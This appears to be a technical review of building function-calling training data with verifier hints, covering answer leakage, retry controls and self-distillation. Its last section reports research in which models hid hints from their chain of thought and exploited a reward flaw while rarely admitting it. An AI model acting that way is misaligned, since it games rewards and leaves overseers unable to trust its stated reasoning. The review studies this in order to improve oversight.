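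**Capping the share of corrected calls** in the training data limits the damage if some hints leaked the answer. The best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who started with solutions written without the answer, then added solutions written with the answer in view for the problems the model had failed. When the added solutions made up 45.8% of the data, the student's score fell by 4.0 points. In a second experiment with a different model, they made up 27.6%, and the score fell by 1.5 points. These results can't establish a safe share, because the models differed as well as the shares, and because a good hint reveals much less than the full answer.

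In the example with three attempts at 60%, about 36% of the successful calls needed a correction, which is within the range that Lee and colleagues tested. To lower this share, a pipeline can drop corrected calls, starting with those that had the most revealing hints. It can also allow two plain attempts before the first hint. If the hinted attempt also succeeds 60% of the time, only about 10% of the successful calls will come from it, and none have to be discarded.

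## Testing whether hints beat plain retries

Allowing plain attempts before the first hint works well only if plain attempts fix many calls. They will always fix some, so a success after a hint doesn't show that the hint helped. Measuring what hints contribute requires comparing the success rate with hints to the same reasoner's success rate with the same number of attempts and no hints.

### The equal-attempts control

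Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, define the two success rates to compare. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $Y_t$ the model's attempt number $t$, and $V(Y_t)$ equal to 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 otherwise. Both rates are the average, over all tasks, of

$$\max_{1\le t\le K}V(Y_t),$$

which is 1 if any of the $K$ attempts is correct. For Pass@K, the model writes every attempt from $x$ alone. For Seq@K, it also sees all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each. The value of the feedback is Seq@K minus Pass@K.

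For HardGen, $K$ is 3 and $x$ is the reasoner's first prompt. The plain retries must keep the advanced tool's description, or the comparison would measure the effect of the description along with that of the hints. They must also start from the same state, with the results of earlier calls in the prompt, and stop at the first success as judged by the same checker.

The model's sampling temperature must be above zero. Verma (2026) compares ways of retrying failed programs in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, and reports that at temperature zero the model wrote the same program on every retry. A test at that setting would make plain retries look worthless even if they help at higher temperatures. Verma also started every condition from the same first attempts, so the conditions differed only in their retries.

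A hinted attempt uses more compute than a plain retry because it needs a call to the verifier and a longer prompt. Anyone comparing the two at equal numbers of attempts should therefore report token counts as well.

### HardGen's comparison

Hao and colleagues compared three models with and without the verifier's feedback, with an attempt limit of three:

| Model | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain in points |
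|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.80% | 90.14% | 12.34 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 82.57% | 92.78% | 10.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.98% | 95.60% | 11.62 |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. In the table's caption, Hao and colleagues write that they trained the three models by RL on data made with or without feedback. In the text, they credit the gains to the refinement loop, which suggests the figures are success rates during data generation. The figures probably are success rates, because the paper names no benchmark for them and describes no other training of models above 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion. The 90.14% is also close to the 89% that the same model reached when generating data with three attempts. If the caption is right, the table would be much stronger evidence for feedback, because it would show better models and not just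 more correct calls.

The figures without feedback are ambiguous too. If the models had three attempts there as well, the comparison already includes the control, and the hints are worth 10 to 12 points. If they had only one attempt, the gain also includes the effect of two more attempts, which could be larger than the effect of the hints. With independent attempts, the smallest model would reach

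$$1-(1-0.778)^3\approx98.9\%$$

without any hints, well above the 90.14% it reached with them. The other two would reach 99.5% and 99.6%.

But real failures are correlated, because a call that the reasoner gets wrong once is probably hard. If the reasoner always gets 70% of the calls right and has a 26% chance on each attempt at the others, it still succeeds on 77.8% of first attempts, but three plain attempts reach only 87.8%. A single-attempt rate of 77.8% is compatible with any three-attempt rate from 77.8%, if retries never help, to 98.9%, if attempts are independent. The figure with feedback lies inside this range, so we can only tell whether the hints did better by running plain retries.

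Plain retries wouldn't have to succeed very often to match the hints. If 77.8% is a single-attempt rate, the loop corrected 12.34 of the 22.20 points of failures, or 56%. Two plain retries would correct as many if each had a 33% chance of success. For the other two models, the chance would have to be 36% and 48%. Hao and colleagues could have measured the retry success rate with little compute by rerunning only the failed calls.

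### Graph colouring in 2023

An early experiment with this control found no benefit from detailed feedback. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, asked GPT-4 to colour 100 small networks so that no two connected points shared a colour. It got 16% right on the first attempt. They then allowed up to 15 more attempts, using a reliable program to check each answer. The feedback after a wrong answer took one of three forms: a statement that the answer was wrong, one pair of connected points that shared a colour, or a list of all such pairs. All three raised the score to nearly 40%, with no significant difference between them.

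Stechly and colleagues instead took 15 independent answers to the original prompt and let the program pick any correct one. The score was also 40%. They concluded that the extra attempts explained most of the improvement. With 100 networks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from detailed feedback, but not a large one.

The checker was still essential because it ended the retries once an answer was correct. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, the score fell to 1%. It had produced a correct colouring for 40 of the networks at some point, but recognised none of them as correct. HardGen's comparison with the recorded call does the same job as the reliable checker, and plain retries would benefit from it just as much as hinted ones. So the ground truth can make retries useful even if it never appears in a hint.

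### Repairing code with equal attempts

Researchers have since tested feedback more often on code, where tests can show a model exactly how its program failed. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair with fresh sampling, using the same number of samples for each, and found that repair was not always better, especially when that number was small. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts consistently did better than successive ones on a coding benchmark, even when the model saw the errors from running its earlier programs.

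Verma's experiment separates the effect of seeing a failed attempt from the effect of the feedback. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote programs for 378 short tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, the model got the original prompt again. In another, it saw its failed program and was told that the program was wrong. In a third, it also saw the failing input, the expected value and the value its program produced. A fourth condition added an instruction to diagnose the error before rewriting.

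| Share of tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Plain retries | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test output and written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points when compared with a single attempt, but that model scores 6.1 points lower with test output than with plain retries. Test output gave no measurable gain over the bare notice at any model size, even though it included the expected value.

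Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the failed program. After seeing it, the models wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for plain retries. Anchoring does less harm when the failed program is nearly right. Across six model configurations, including some from a second model family, the loss from seeing the failed program shrank as the model's first-attempt score rose.

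HardGen's refinement prompt also contains the reasoner's failed call and the reasoning behind it, so the reasoner could anchor on them. The harm may be smaller, because correcting a function call often takes only a small edit, such as changing an argument value. But a reasoner that has planned the wrong sequence of tools might do better to start again.

Stronger models use feedback better. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models with up to five attempts and found that repair raised their scores by 4.9 to 30.0 points over a single attempt. Those gains aren't measured against plain retries, but Arimbur also compared repair with independent samples and found that repair's advantage grew as models became more capable. The repair runs used temperature zero, where repeated samples would be identical, so the independent samples must have used a different setting. This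 could account for some of the difference.

Yen and colleagues compared retries after feedback with independent attempts, using the same temperature for both. On two coding benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more tasks within five attempts when it was told only that its program had failed than when the attempts were independent. The same feedback changed the results for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Even when the feedback included details of the failed tests, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its retries, while Sonnet 4.6 never did.

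### Coding agents that resume failed attempts

The strongest evidence for detailed guidance comes from longer tasks. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that call a tool to run shell commands. The system saves the agent's files and conversation after every turn. When an attempt fails, the model that runs the agent reviews the attempt and the output of the hidden tests. It then picks an earlier turn to branch from and writes the first action of the new branch, and the agent continues without further guidance. A failed task gets up to four branches in a first round and up to three in a second.

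Liu and colleagues tested five models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software engineering tasks. The last column below is an estimate. It assumes each task has its own chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) fitted to the measured success rates for one and four attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Four independent attempts | SPROUT, up to eight attempts | Eight independent attempts (estimated) |
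|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 77% |

SPROUT solved more tasks than four independent attempts with every model, but it had up to twice as many chances. It clearly beats the estimate for eight attempts only with GPT-5.6 Luna, and would probably fall below it with Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5. The estimate is rough and would be too high if some tasks are impossible for a model. SPROUT's token savings are more certain. It used 32% to 52% of the tokens of four independent attempts, because each branch keeps the work done before the turn it resumes from.

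Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using only GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that gained the most over independent attempts. Without the guiding first action, the agent resumed from the chosen turn on its own, and the score fell from 85.8% to 49.6%. When the reviewer knew that an attempt had failed but couldn't see the test output, the score was 53.1%, only 3.5 points, or four tasks, higher than without the guiding action.

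These variants ran different numbers of branches: 325 for the full system, 183 without guidance, and 153 without test output. This is probably because the reviewer may propose fewer branches than the maximum. The difference in branches is unlikely to explain most of the gap in scores. In a separate experiment with the same model, the first attempts solved 52 of the 113 tasks. If the variants started from the same attempts, 183 unguided branches solved 4 of the remaining 61 tasks, while 325 guided branches solved 45.

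Resuming without guidance also did worse than the 68.1% from four fresh attempts. The agent's prompt still contained the reasoning that had led to the failure, so this looks like the anchoring that Verma measured.

The separate experiment makes a fairer comparison because it fixes the maximum number of branches. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 76.1% of the tasks with eight branches planned together in one round. With eight rounds of one branch each, it solved 91.2% and used 29% fewer tokens. Planning 32 branches in a single round raised the single-round result only to 77.9%. In successive rounds, the reviewer sees the test output of every new failure before it plans the next branch, and this information seems to help far more than extra attempts. The result for eight branches in one round may be slightly too low, because Liu and colleagues drew them at random from a set of 32 instead of asking the reviewer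 for its best eight.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to what the feedback's writer knew. Yen and colleagues tested this on assistant tasks that a grader scores against a list of requirements, called a rubric. They counted how many of the requirements that a model failed on its first attempt it met in its best later attempt:

| What the model got after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
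|---|---|
| The original prompt again | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice of failure | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that hadn't seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

A critique alone did no better than a plain retry, and access to the rubric doubled the repair rate. SPROUT's guidance also helped little when its writer couldn't see the test output. Jiang and colleagues likewise found large gains when the feedback's writer knew the answer. Given ten attempts at each problem from the AIME 2024 maths competition, the model Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% with detailed feedback from a stronger model, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. They didn't test independent attempts, so part of the gap could come from the model repeating itself after uninformative feedback.

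A model also has to be able to use the information. In the graph-colouring experiment, GPT-4 received correct and complete lists of clashes that it couldn't reliably have found itself, but the lists didn't help it. Knowing that two points clash doesn't show which one to change, and changing either can cause a new clash. Similarly, Verma's small models gained nothing from seeing the expected value. In the newer models that Yen and colleagues tested, the benefit of feedback was hard to predict from ordinary scores. Across 26 pairs of model and benchmark, the gain from four more independent attempts had almost no correlation with the gain from four more attempts with feedback (−0.08, interval −0.47 to 0.31).

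Task length matters because a fresh attempt has to get every step right again, while an agent that resumes after seven correct steps only has to get the eighth right. Starting over on a short program repeats little work and avoids anchoring on the failed attempt.

HardGen keeps every correct call and retries only the one that failed, which saves earlier work even without hints. Plain retries would have the same advantage, so SPROUT's lower token use doesn't support HardGen's hints. But HardGen's verifier has the correct call, which is more informative than test output. Its hints probably beat plain retries, particularly on calls that the reasoner almost never gets right, but the verifier's access to the answer also makes it hard to know why the hints work.

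### A leaked answer also beats plain retries

Hints that contained the full call would get the best possible score against the equal-attempts control. The control can show when hints are no better than plain retries, but when hints do better, the cause can be useful advice, a leaked answer or both.

Yen and colleagues found that in 15 of 100 tasks in their coding benchmarks, the tests called a function whose name the prompt never mentioned. One task asked for a function that checks whether any of several bank accounts has gone below zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named it `below_zero_main` and failed. The feedback showed a test that called `any_account_below_zero`, so Sonnet changed the name, kept the logic and passed. Plain retries could have succeeded only by guessing the name. Yen and colleagues left these tasks out of their coding comparisons. Including them would have made the feedback look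 more useful than it was.

HardGen's requests can have the same fault. In one, the user never mentions the search limit of 20 results. Hints could therefore outperform retries most on the requests that most need rewriting.

Filters don't fully solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues masked the final answer wherever it appeared in full in the feedback, but left in the intermediate steps, which can contain most of a solution. Liu and colleagues forbid SPROUT's reviewer from mentioning hidden tests, partly because agents given hints as messages often quoted test names or expected values from the hints.

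A better experiment would add information one step at a time, as Verma did, and include a verifier that lacks the answer, like the critic that hadn't seen the rubric:

| What the reasoner gets after a failure | What a gain over the row above would show |
|---|---|
| The original prompt again | The value of another attempt (compared with a single attempt) |
| Its failed call and a notice that it was wrong | The effect of seeing the failure, which may be negative |
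| The same, with a hint from a verifier without the ground truth | The value of advice based on the request, the schemas and the tool outputs |
| The same, with a hint from a verifier with the ground truth | The value of knowing the answer, through better advice or leaks |

With 2,000 calls in each condition and success rates near 90%, a difference of about two points would be statistically significant. The calls that succeed only in the last condition deserve the closest audit, because neither a retry nor advice from public information fixed them. Some will be hard calls for which the verifier chose the right advice, and in others the reasoner will have copied a value from the hint that it had no other way to find.

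## Turning corrected attempts into training data

The reasoner in a correction loop has the advanced tool's description and often some hints, but the student will get only a request and some tool schemas. Whoever builds the training data must therefore decide what to put in the student's prompt and which text to train the student to write. There are four main options, and a leaked answer gets into the training data differently with each.

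| Training choice | Text the student learns from | How a leaked answer gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The reasoner's corrected reasoning and call | The student copies reasoning that relied on the leak |
| RL on requests and recorded calls | The student's own attempts | Leaks keep requests in the data that nobody could solve as written |
| RL with hints that later disappear | The student's own attempts, written with help | Copying from the hint earns the reward |
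| Self-distillation | The student's own attempts, scored by a copy that has the hint | The copy favours the leaked value |

### Imitating the corrected reasoning

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to write a text $y$ after a prompt $x$ that contains the request and the schemas. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to each word. But the reasoner wrote $y$ after reading a hint as well, and the hint is missing from this formula. The student can't tell what the hint was, so it learns to write what the reasoner wrote on average across all hints.

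In the earlier example, with three attempts that each succeed 60% of the time, about 36% of the successful calls come after a hint. If the chain of thought for each of those calls opens with a comment on the verifier's feedback, a student that imitated the data perfectly would open about 36% of its own chains of thought with comments on feedback it never received. It would probably do this most on hard requests, because those needed the most hints.

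HardGen's prompts make this problem more likely because they ask the reasoner what the feedback shows. Hao and colleagues don't describe removing the reply from the reasoning they keep. The complete trajectory they print, in which the model reads files in two folders, contains no comments about feedback, but the reasoner may have solved that task without a hint. The training turn that Xu and colleagues print doesn't show whether FunReason-MT has the problem either, but anyone could search their public data for phrases such as "the feedback" and "my previous attempt".

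If the corrected reasoning refers to the failed call or the hint, one remedy is to keep both in the student's prompt so that the reasoning makes sense. This trains the student to respond to feedback, which is useful when tools return errors, but gives it little training in making the right call the first time.

Another remedy is to delete the sentences that mention feedback, but this leaves any leaked value in place. Suppose the reasoner took the zip code 83214 from a hint and used it without a lookup. The student can't infer that number from its prompt, so the example can only teach it the general habit of making up a plausible zip code when it doesn't have one, which is the error the loop was supposed to correct.

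### Training on the student's own attempts

RL doesn't need the corrected reasoning at all. The pipeline keeps the request, the schemas and the ground-truth call, and the student writes its own reasoning. Under GRPO, a widely used RL method, the student makes a group of attempts at each request, and attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the text of each attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it's negative. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The reasoner's text appears nowhere in this calculation, so the student can't learn to copy it.

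Hao and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B by supervised fine-tuning and another by RL, and the RL version scored higher on BFCL's multi-turn tasks (63.13 against 49.65). The wording of the corrected reasoning therefore contributed little to their best model. The comparison doesn't show that this reasoning was bad, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

For RL, the correction loop mostly serves to select requests. The recorded calls existed before the reasoner wrote anything, and the loop only determines which of them stay in the data. (Earlier reasoning might also remain in the student's prompt on later turns of a conversation, where it could influence the student without being a text to imitate.)

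A leak can still do harm through this selection. For example, the search with the unstated limit of 20 results is kept only if a hint or the description reveals the limit. Suppose the student guesses 20 in 5% of its attempts. There is then a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. If exactly one is right, it scores +3.87, more than twice as much as a right attempt in the group with four. This strongly pushes the student towards using a limit of 20, although nothing in the request implied that limit.

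Redoing each call without hints or the description, preferably with a stronger model, would filter out most such requests.

### Hints that disappear during training

Some requests are too hard for the student to learn from on its own. If it succeeds on 2% of attempts, every attempt fails in 72% of groups of 16, and it learns nothing from those groups. Adding a hint to the student's prompt can produce enough successes to learn from.

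The hint shouldn't make the request trivial, though. If it gives away the full call and all 16 attempts succeed, every attempt's reward equals the average and the student again learns nothing. A leak does more harm when only some attempts use it. If 12 attempts copy the call from the hint and four ignore the hint and fail, training strengthens the copying. The reward rises, but the student may be no better at handling requests without hints.

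One way to prevent such dependence is to withdraw the help as training proceeds. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review several methods of this kind from mathematics. R3 first gives the student a problem and all but the last few words of its solution, then removes more of the solution until the student writes all of it. AdaBack sets the amount of help for each problem separately and gives more on problems the student still fails. Robert and Qader also cite a theoretical result, for a method called UFT, that a weak model can take exponentially long to find a good solution without initial help.

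This approach suits function calls. For the ticket request, the pipeline could first supply both lookups and their results, and have the student write only the purchase. Later it could supply one lookup, and finally none. The zip codes would come from tool results in the prompt, so the student would never have to explain a number it had no way to know.

HardGen's data already provides this kind of help. Hao and colleagues train on one response at a time, so the student always continues from a correct history. They don't describe withdrawing this help. A deployed model has to continue from its own earlier calls, including the wrong ones, and this training gives it no practice at that.

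### Corrections in the agent's own voice

SPROUT, the system for coding agents that resumes failed attempts from an earlier turn, uses guidance to shape what the agent does, then removes that guidance from the training example.

The first is a user hint, a message added to the conversation before the agent continues. Agents often repeated these messages or cited them as reasons for later actions, so deleting the hints before training left replies that referred to missing messages. In the ticket request, the agent might say "as suggested, I'll get the zip codes first" when the training data no longer contained the suggestion.

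The second, which SPROUT uses, is a starting turn, in which the model writes the correction as the agent's own next step, with brief reasoning followed by tool calls. The system runs those calls, so the results are real. For the ticket request, the model might note that `buy_tickets` takes zip codes while the user gave town names, and then call `get_zipcode` for Rivermist. Nothing has to be deleted afterwards, because the turn makes sense without any message before it.

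SPROUT's prompts also restrict what a starting turn may contain. The turn may include a hypothesis to test based on knowledge of a later failure, but it can't present that hypothesis as something the agent has observed. Any claim that work is finished or that tests have passed needs support from earlier in the conversation. For function calls, these rules would allow a lookup suggested by a hint but not a zip code that no tool had returned.

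For training, SPROUT builds a group of eight attempts at each task. The student first makes two independent attempts. Three branches then start from some point in each of them. If at least one of the first two attempts succeeded, the branches continue without guidance. If both failed, the process takes several steps:

1. A reviewer reads the failed attempts and the test output, picks turns to resume from, and writes a corrective direction for each.
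2. The model writes a starting turn from the conversation so far and that direction, without seeing the test output or the reviewer's analysis.
3. A judge rejects turns that mention hidden tests, other branches or the fact that the agent is resuming.
4. The system runs the turn's tool calls, and the agent continues by itself.

The student plays all the roles in the first two steps, so the corrections don't come from a stronger model. The separation between those steps resembles Chen and colleagues' two-step method for maths hints. It limits what can leak, but the direction may still include a detail from the tests.

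A successful guided branch scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, so the student never learns to avoid a correction just because the rest of the branch failed. The two original failures can get negative scores once some branches succeed. If three of the six branches succeed, each original failure scores −0.77.

Liu and colleagues admit that a mismatch remains. RL methods of this kind reuse attempts that a slightly older version of the model wrote, and they correct for the difference with a ratio of probabilities. Liu and colleagues calculate it word by word, but for a whole turn $y$ it amounts to

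$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the older version. A guided turn came from $\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,g)$, where $g$ is the guidance, so the denominator is wrong. If the model would write the turn 1% of the time without guidance and 80% of the time with it, the correct ratio would start at 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125. SPROUT's ratio starts at 1, which is 80 times as large.

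This exaggeration is partly intended, because it lets the student learn a step it would almost never take by itself. But the exaggeration applies equally to a step that nobody could have justified from the conversation. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the method as distilling guided behaviour into the student, and don't claim it is on-policy RL (training on text that the unaided student wrote). The judge can check that a turn reads naturally, but this is weaker evidence than showing that the student could have thought of it.

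Qwen3.8-27B scored 7 to 25 percentage points higher on three coding benchmarks after SPROUT training than after ordinary GRPO. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the starting turns contributed, because Liu and colleagues report no training run that used user hints instead.

### Learning from a copy that has the hint

In self-distillation, the student writes an attempt without help. A copy of the same model then reads that attempt together with some extra information, called the reference, which may be a solution, an answer or a hint. The copy, known as the teacher, writes nothing itself. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability to every possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

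$$\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $r$ is the reference, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. In many versions $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose the student is about to name its first tool for the ticket request and gives `buy_tickets` a probability of 80% and `get_zipcode` 20%. A teacher with the hint that the purchase needs zip codes might give them 10% and 90%. The KL divergence is then

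$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx1.15,$$

and training makes the student more likely to choose `get_zipcode`. The student gets a signal like this at every word, even if the attempt fails, whereas the 0/1 reward gives it one number for the whole attempt.

Now suppose the hint contains the zip code 83214, and the student is about to write the first digit of `zipcodeA`. If the student gives all ten digits equal probability and the teacher gives 8 a probability of 1, the divergence is $\ln 10\approx2.30$. This one leaked digit produces twice as much loss as the useful correction. Published versions often cap how much any single word can contribute to the loss, which should weaken the effect. Keeping the zip code out of the hint is still the better protection, and Wang and colleagues' rules for their tool-using maths agent are meant to keep answers out of hints in the same way.

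### Improvement without the right reference

A student may improve without learning from the reference. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) tested whether the reference mattered by removing it or replacing it with a solution to a different problem. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on maths and science problems. These models can either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer more directly. The student always answered directly, while the teacher used either mode.

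The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on two maths competitions, averaged over 12 answers per problem.

| Teacher | Reference | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Direct mode | Correct solution | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| Direct mode | Solution to another problem | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| Thinking mode | Correct solution | 52.8% | 31.7% |
| Thinking mode | None | 51.1% | 36.9% |

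With the direct-mode teacher, using the wrong solution instead of the right one raised scores by more than 11 points on both tests. The same change also helped the two smaller models on the maths competitions, but not on the science benchmarks.

A teacher in thinking mode can help without a reference because it already differs from the student. Its probabilities reflect how the model would continue if it were reasoning at length, so the student may be learning to use an ability the model already had. A direct-mode teacher without a reference would be identical to the untrained student, so it would provide no training signal at first.

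That makes the result with swapped solutions more puzzling. The teacher's prompt could be part of the explanation. Along with the reference solution, it includes instructions to think step by step, explore different approaches and backtrack when something doesn't work, and these stay the same when the solution is swapped. The instructions might account for some of the gain over the untrained model, while the correct solution could reduce that gain by limiting the teacher to one approach.

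The improvement over the untrained model could be inflated, because Shrestha and Tessier used a penalty of 1.3 against repeated text when they tested students of the direct-mode teacher, but none (a setting of 1.0) when they tested the untrained model. This difference can't explain why the swapped solution beat the correct one, because both of those students were tested with the same setting. But each condition had only one training run, and each competition has just 30 problems.

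The correct reference sometimes helps. For the 4-billion-parameter model with a thinking teacher, it raised the score from 37.5% to 48.3% on AIME 2025 and from 24.4% to 34.2% on HMMT 2025. But when trained on science data, the smallest model did better on all three science benchmarks without the reference.

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a thinking teacher and tested it in thinking mode on maths problems like those in its training data. The model gained 1.8 points when the teacher was given no reference, 1.7 with the answer to another problem, 2.4 with only the correct answer, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage over no reference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested.

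Their swaps had the opposite effect to those of Shrestha and Tessier. Replacing a solution or a list of key steps with one of the same length from another problem lowered the score by about two points. These were single training runs, but the intervals excluded zero. The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, since Shrestha and Tessier swapped solutions only for direct-mode teachers. Together, their results show that improvement after self-distillation is weak evidence that the student learned what the reference contained.

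A function-calling pipeline could run the same controls by training one student with the right hints, one with hints from other requests, and one with no hints. The teacher and student should both have thinking on or both have it off. Otherwise the students could improve just by becoming more like the thinking version of the model, and the builder might wrongly credit the hints.

How the student reasons during training also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the student wrote direct answers of at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and training improved its performance. When the student wrote long answers in thinking mode instead, training made performance worse, both for Qwen3-1.7B and for SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. Robert and Qader cite similar results by Kaur and colleagues, in which thinking models lost up to 17% of their accuracy. Models that reason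 before they call a function may have the same problem.

Robert and Qader's explanation is that a teacher with access to the answer doesn't need to express doubt. It gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student stops using them even though it still needs to check its work. Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support this explanation. Their teachers discouraged such words both in the training that helped and in the training that hurt. When Zhang and colleagues left those words out of the loss in the training that helped, the student's use of them barely changed and its accuracy didn't improve.

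### How much the copy should see

Robert and Qader propose a general test, which they take from research on robots. Extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have in use, and harmful if the student would have to memorise it. They use this test to rank the kinds of information that a teacher might get, from most to least risky:

1. The final answer
2. A worked solution with its answer
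3. A chain of thought, which need not state the answer
4. A plan without values
5. A rubric listing what a good answer needs
6. Feedback on an error, or a stronger model's actions without its reasoning

They warn that the literature only partly supports this order. Their best evidence for putting the final answer first comes from an experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. The student scored 59.5 on a Chinese exam benchmark when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, and 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints. For the other end of the list, they cite Kara and Ersoy, whose critiques rewrote only the wrong steps of an attempt. Students trained with these critiques scored 5.27 points higher than students trained with full solutions.

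For function calls, the last category needs to be split. A stronger model's actions would be the function calls, so they belong at the top of the list with the final answer. Error feedback can belong almost anywhere on the list, depending on how much it reveals. The hint that `buy_tickets` needs zip codes is partial feedback that the student could work out from the schema, while a hint that corrects `zipcodeA` to 83214 gives the student a final answer.

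Some experiments disagree with the ranking. Shrestha and Tessier compared five references for a direct-mode teacher, using nearly the same set of problems each time. On AIME 2024, their students scored as follows:

| Reference | Score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning by Qwen3-8B, the same model | 69.4% |
| Final answer only | 66.7% |
| Reasoning by Qwen3-32B | 63.3% |
| Solution from the dataset | 61.1% |
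| Abstract hint | 31.1% |

The abstract hint, which should have been among the safest, did worst by 30 points. The final answer did slightly better than the full solution, though that difference could be due to chance.

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that abstract information worked well. They gave a thinking teacher the full solution, the name of a method, a general description of the problem, its category, or only the final answer. For the students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the best abstract version beat the full solution by 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the final answer came within 0.2 points of the full solution. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the full solution was best, 1.8 points ahead of the final answer. Repeated training runs supported an average advantage for the description and the category at the two larger sizes, but the advantage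 was mostly below one point when comparing the students' best scores.

The two papers used their hints differently, which may explain the conflict. Shrestha and Tessier labeled the abstract hint a reference solution in the prompt and asked for "the same final answer", although the hint contained no answer. This could have confused the teacher, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Tian and colleagues also tried the same introduction for all their references, and the abstract ones still did better. Their teacher worked in thinking mode, so it may have been better at turning a vague hint into useful guidance.

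The evidence on giving the teacher the final answer is also mixed. Doing so did harm in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, but roughly matched giving full solutions in the experiments where a model taught itself. All these results come from maths or general exam questions. A student can in principle work out a maths answer from the problem, but it has to look up a value such as a zip code. By Robert and Qader's test, giving the teacher such a value should therefore be riskier than giving it the answer to a maths problem.

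Tian and colleagues also checked their hints for leaks. A text search found no answers. A second check on 1,200 problems, with a model's help, found that some hints gave away the equivalent of the answer:

| Hint | Written by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Written by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a method | 1.42% | 4.17% |
| General description | 0.33% | 2.58% |
| Category | 0.08% | 0.17% |

More abstract hints leaked the answer less, and hints written by the smaller model leaked it more at every level of abstraction. This is a reason to use a strong model to write hints that need to be specific.

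### Reasoning that hides where a call came from

People who oversee AI agents often read the chain of thought to learn why an agent acted. This works only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the action. If the reasoner got a zip code from a hint but wrote that it had "identified the correct code", a reader would think it had looked the code up. A student model trained on such text learns to give plausible reasons for values that came from elsewhere, such as a guess or a memorised training example.

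Models often leave hints out of their reasoning even when nobody asks them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model by RL in settings where a flaw in the scoring offered an easy reward. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In function calling, a reward that checks only the final call likewise gives a model no reason to disclose how it found that call. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may disclose more or less.

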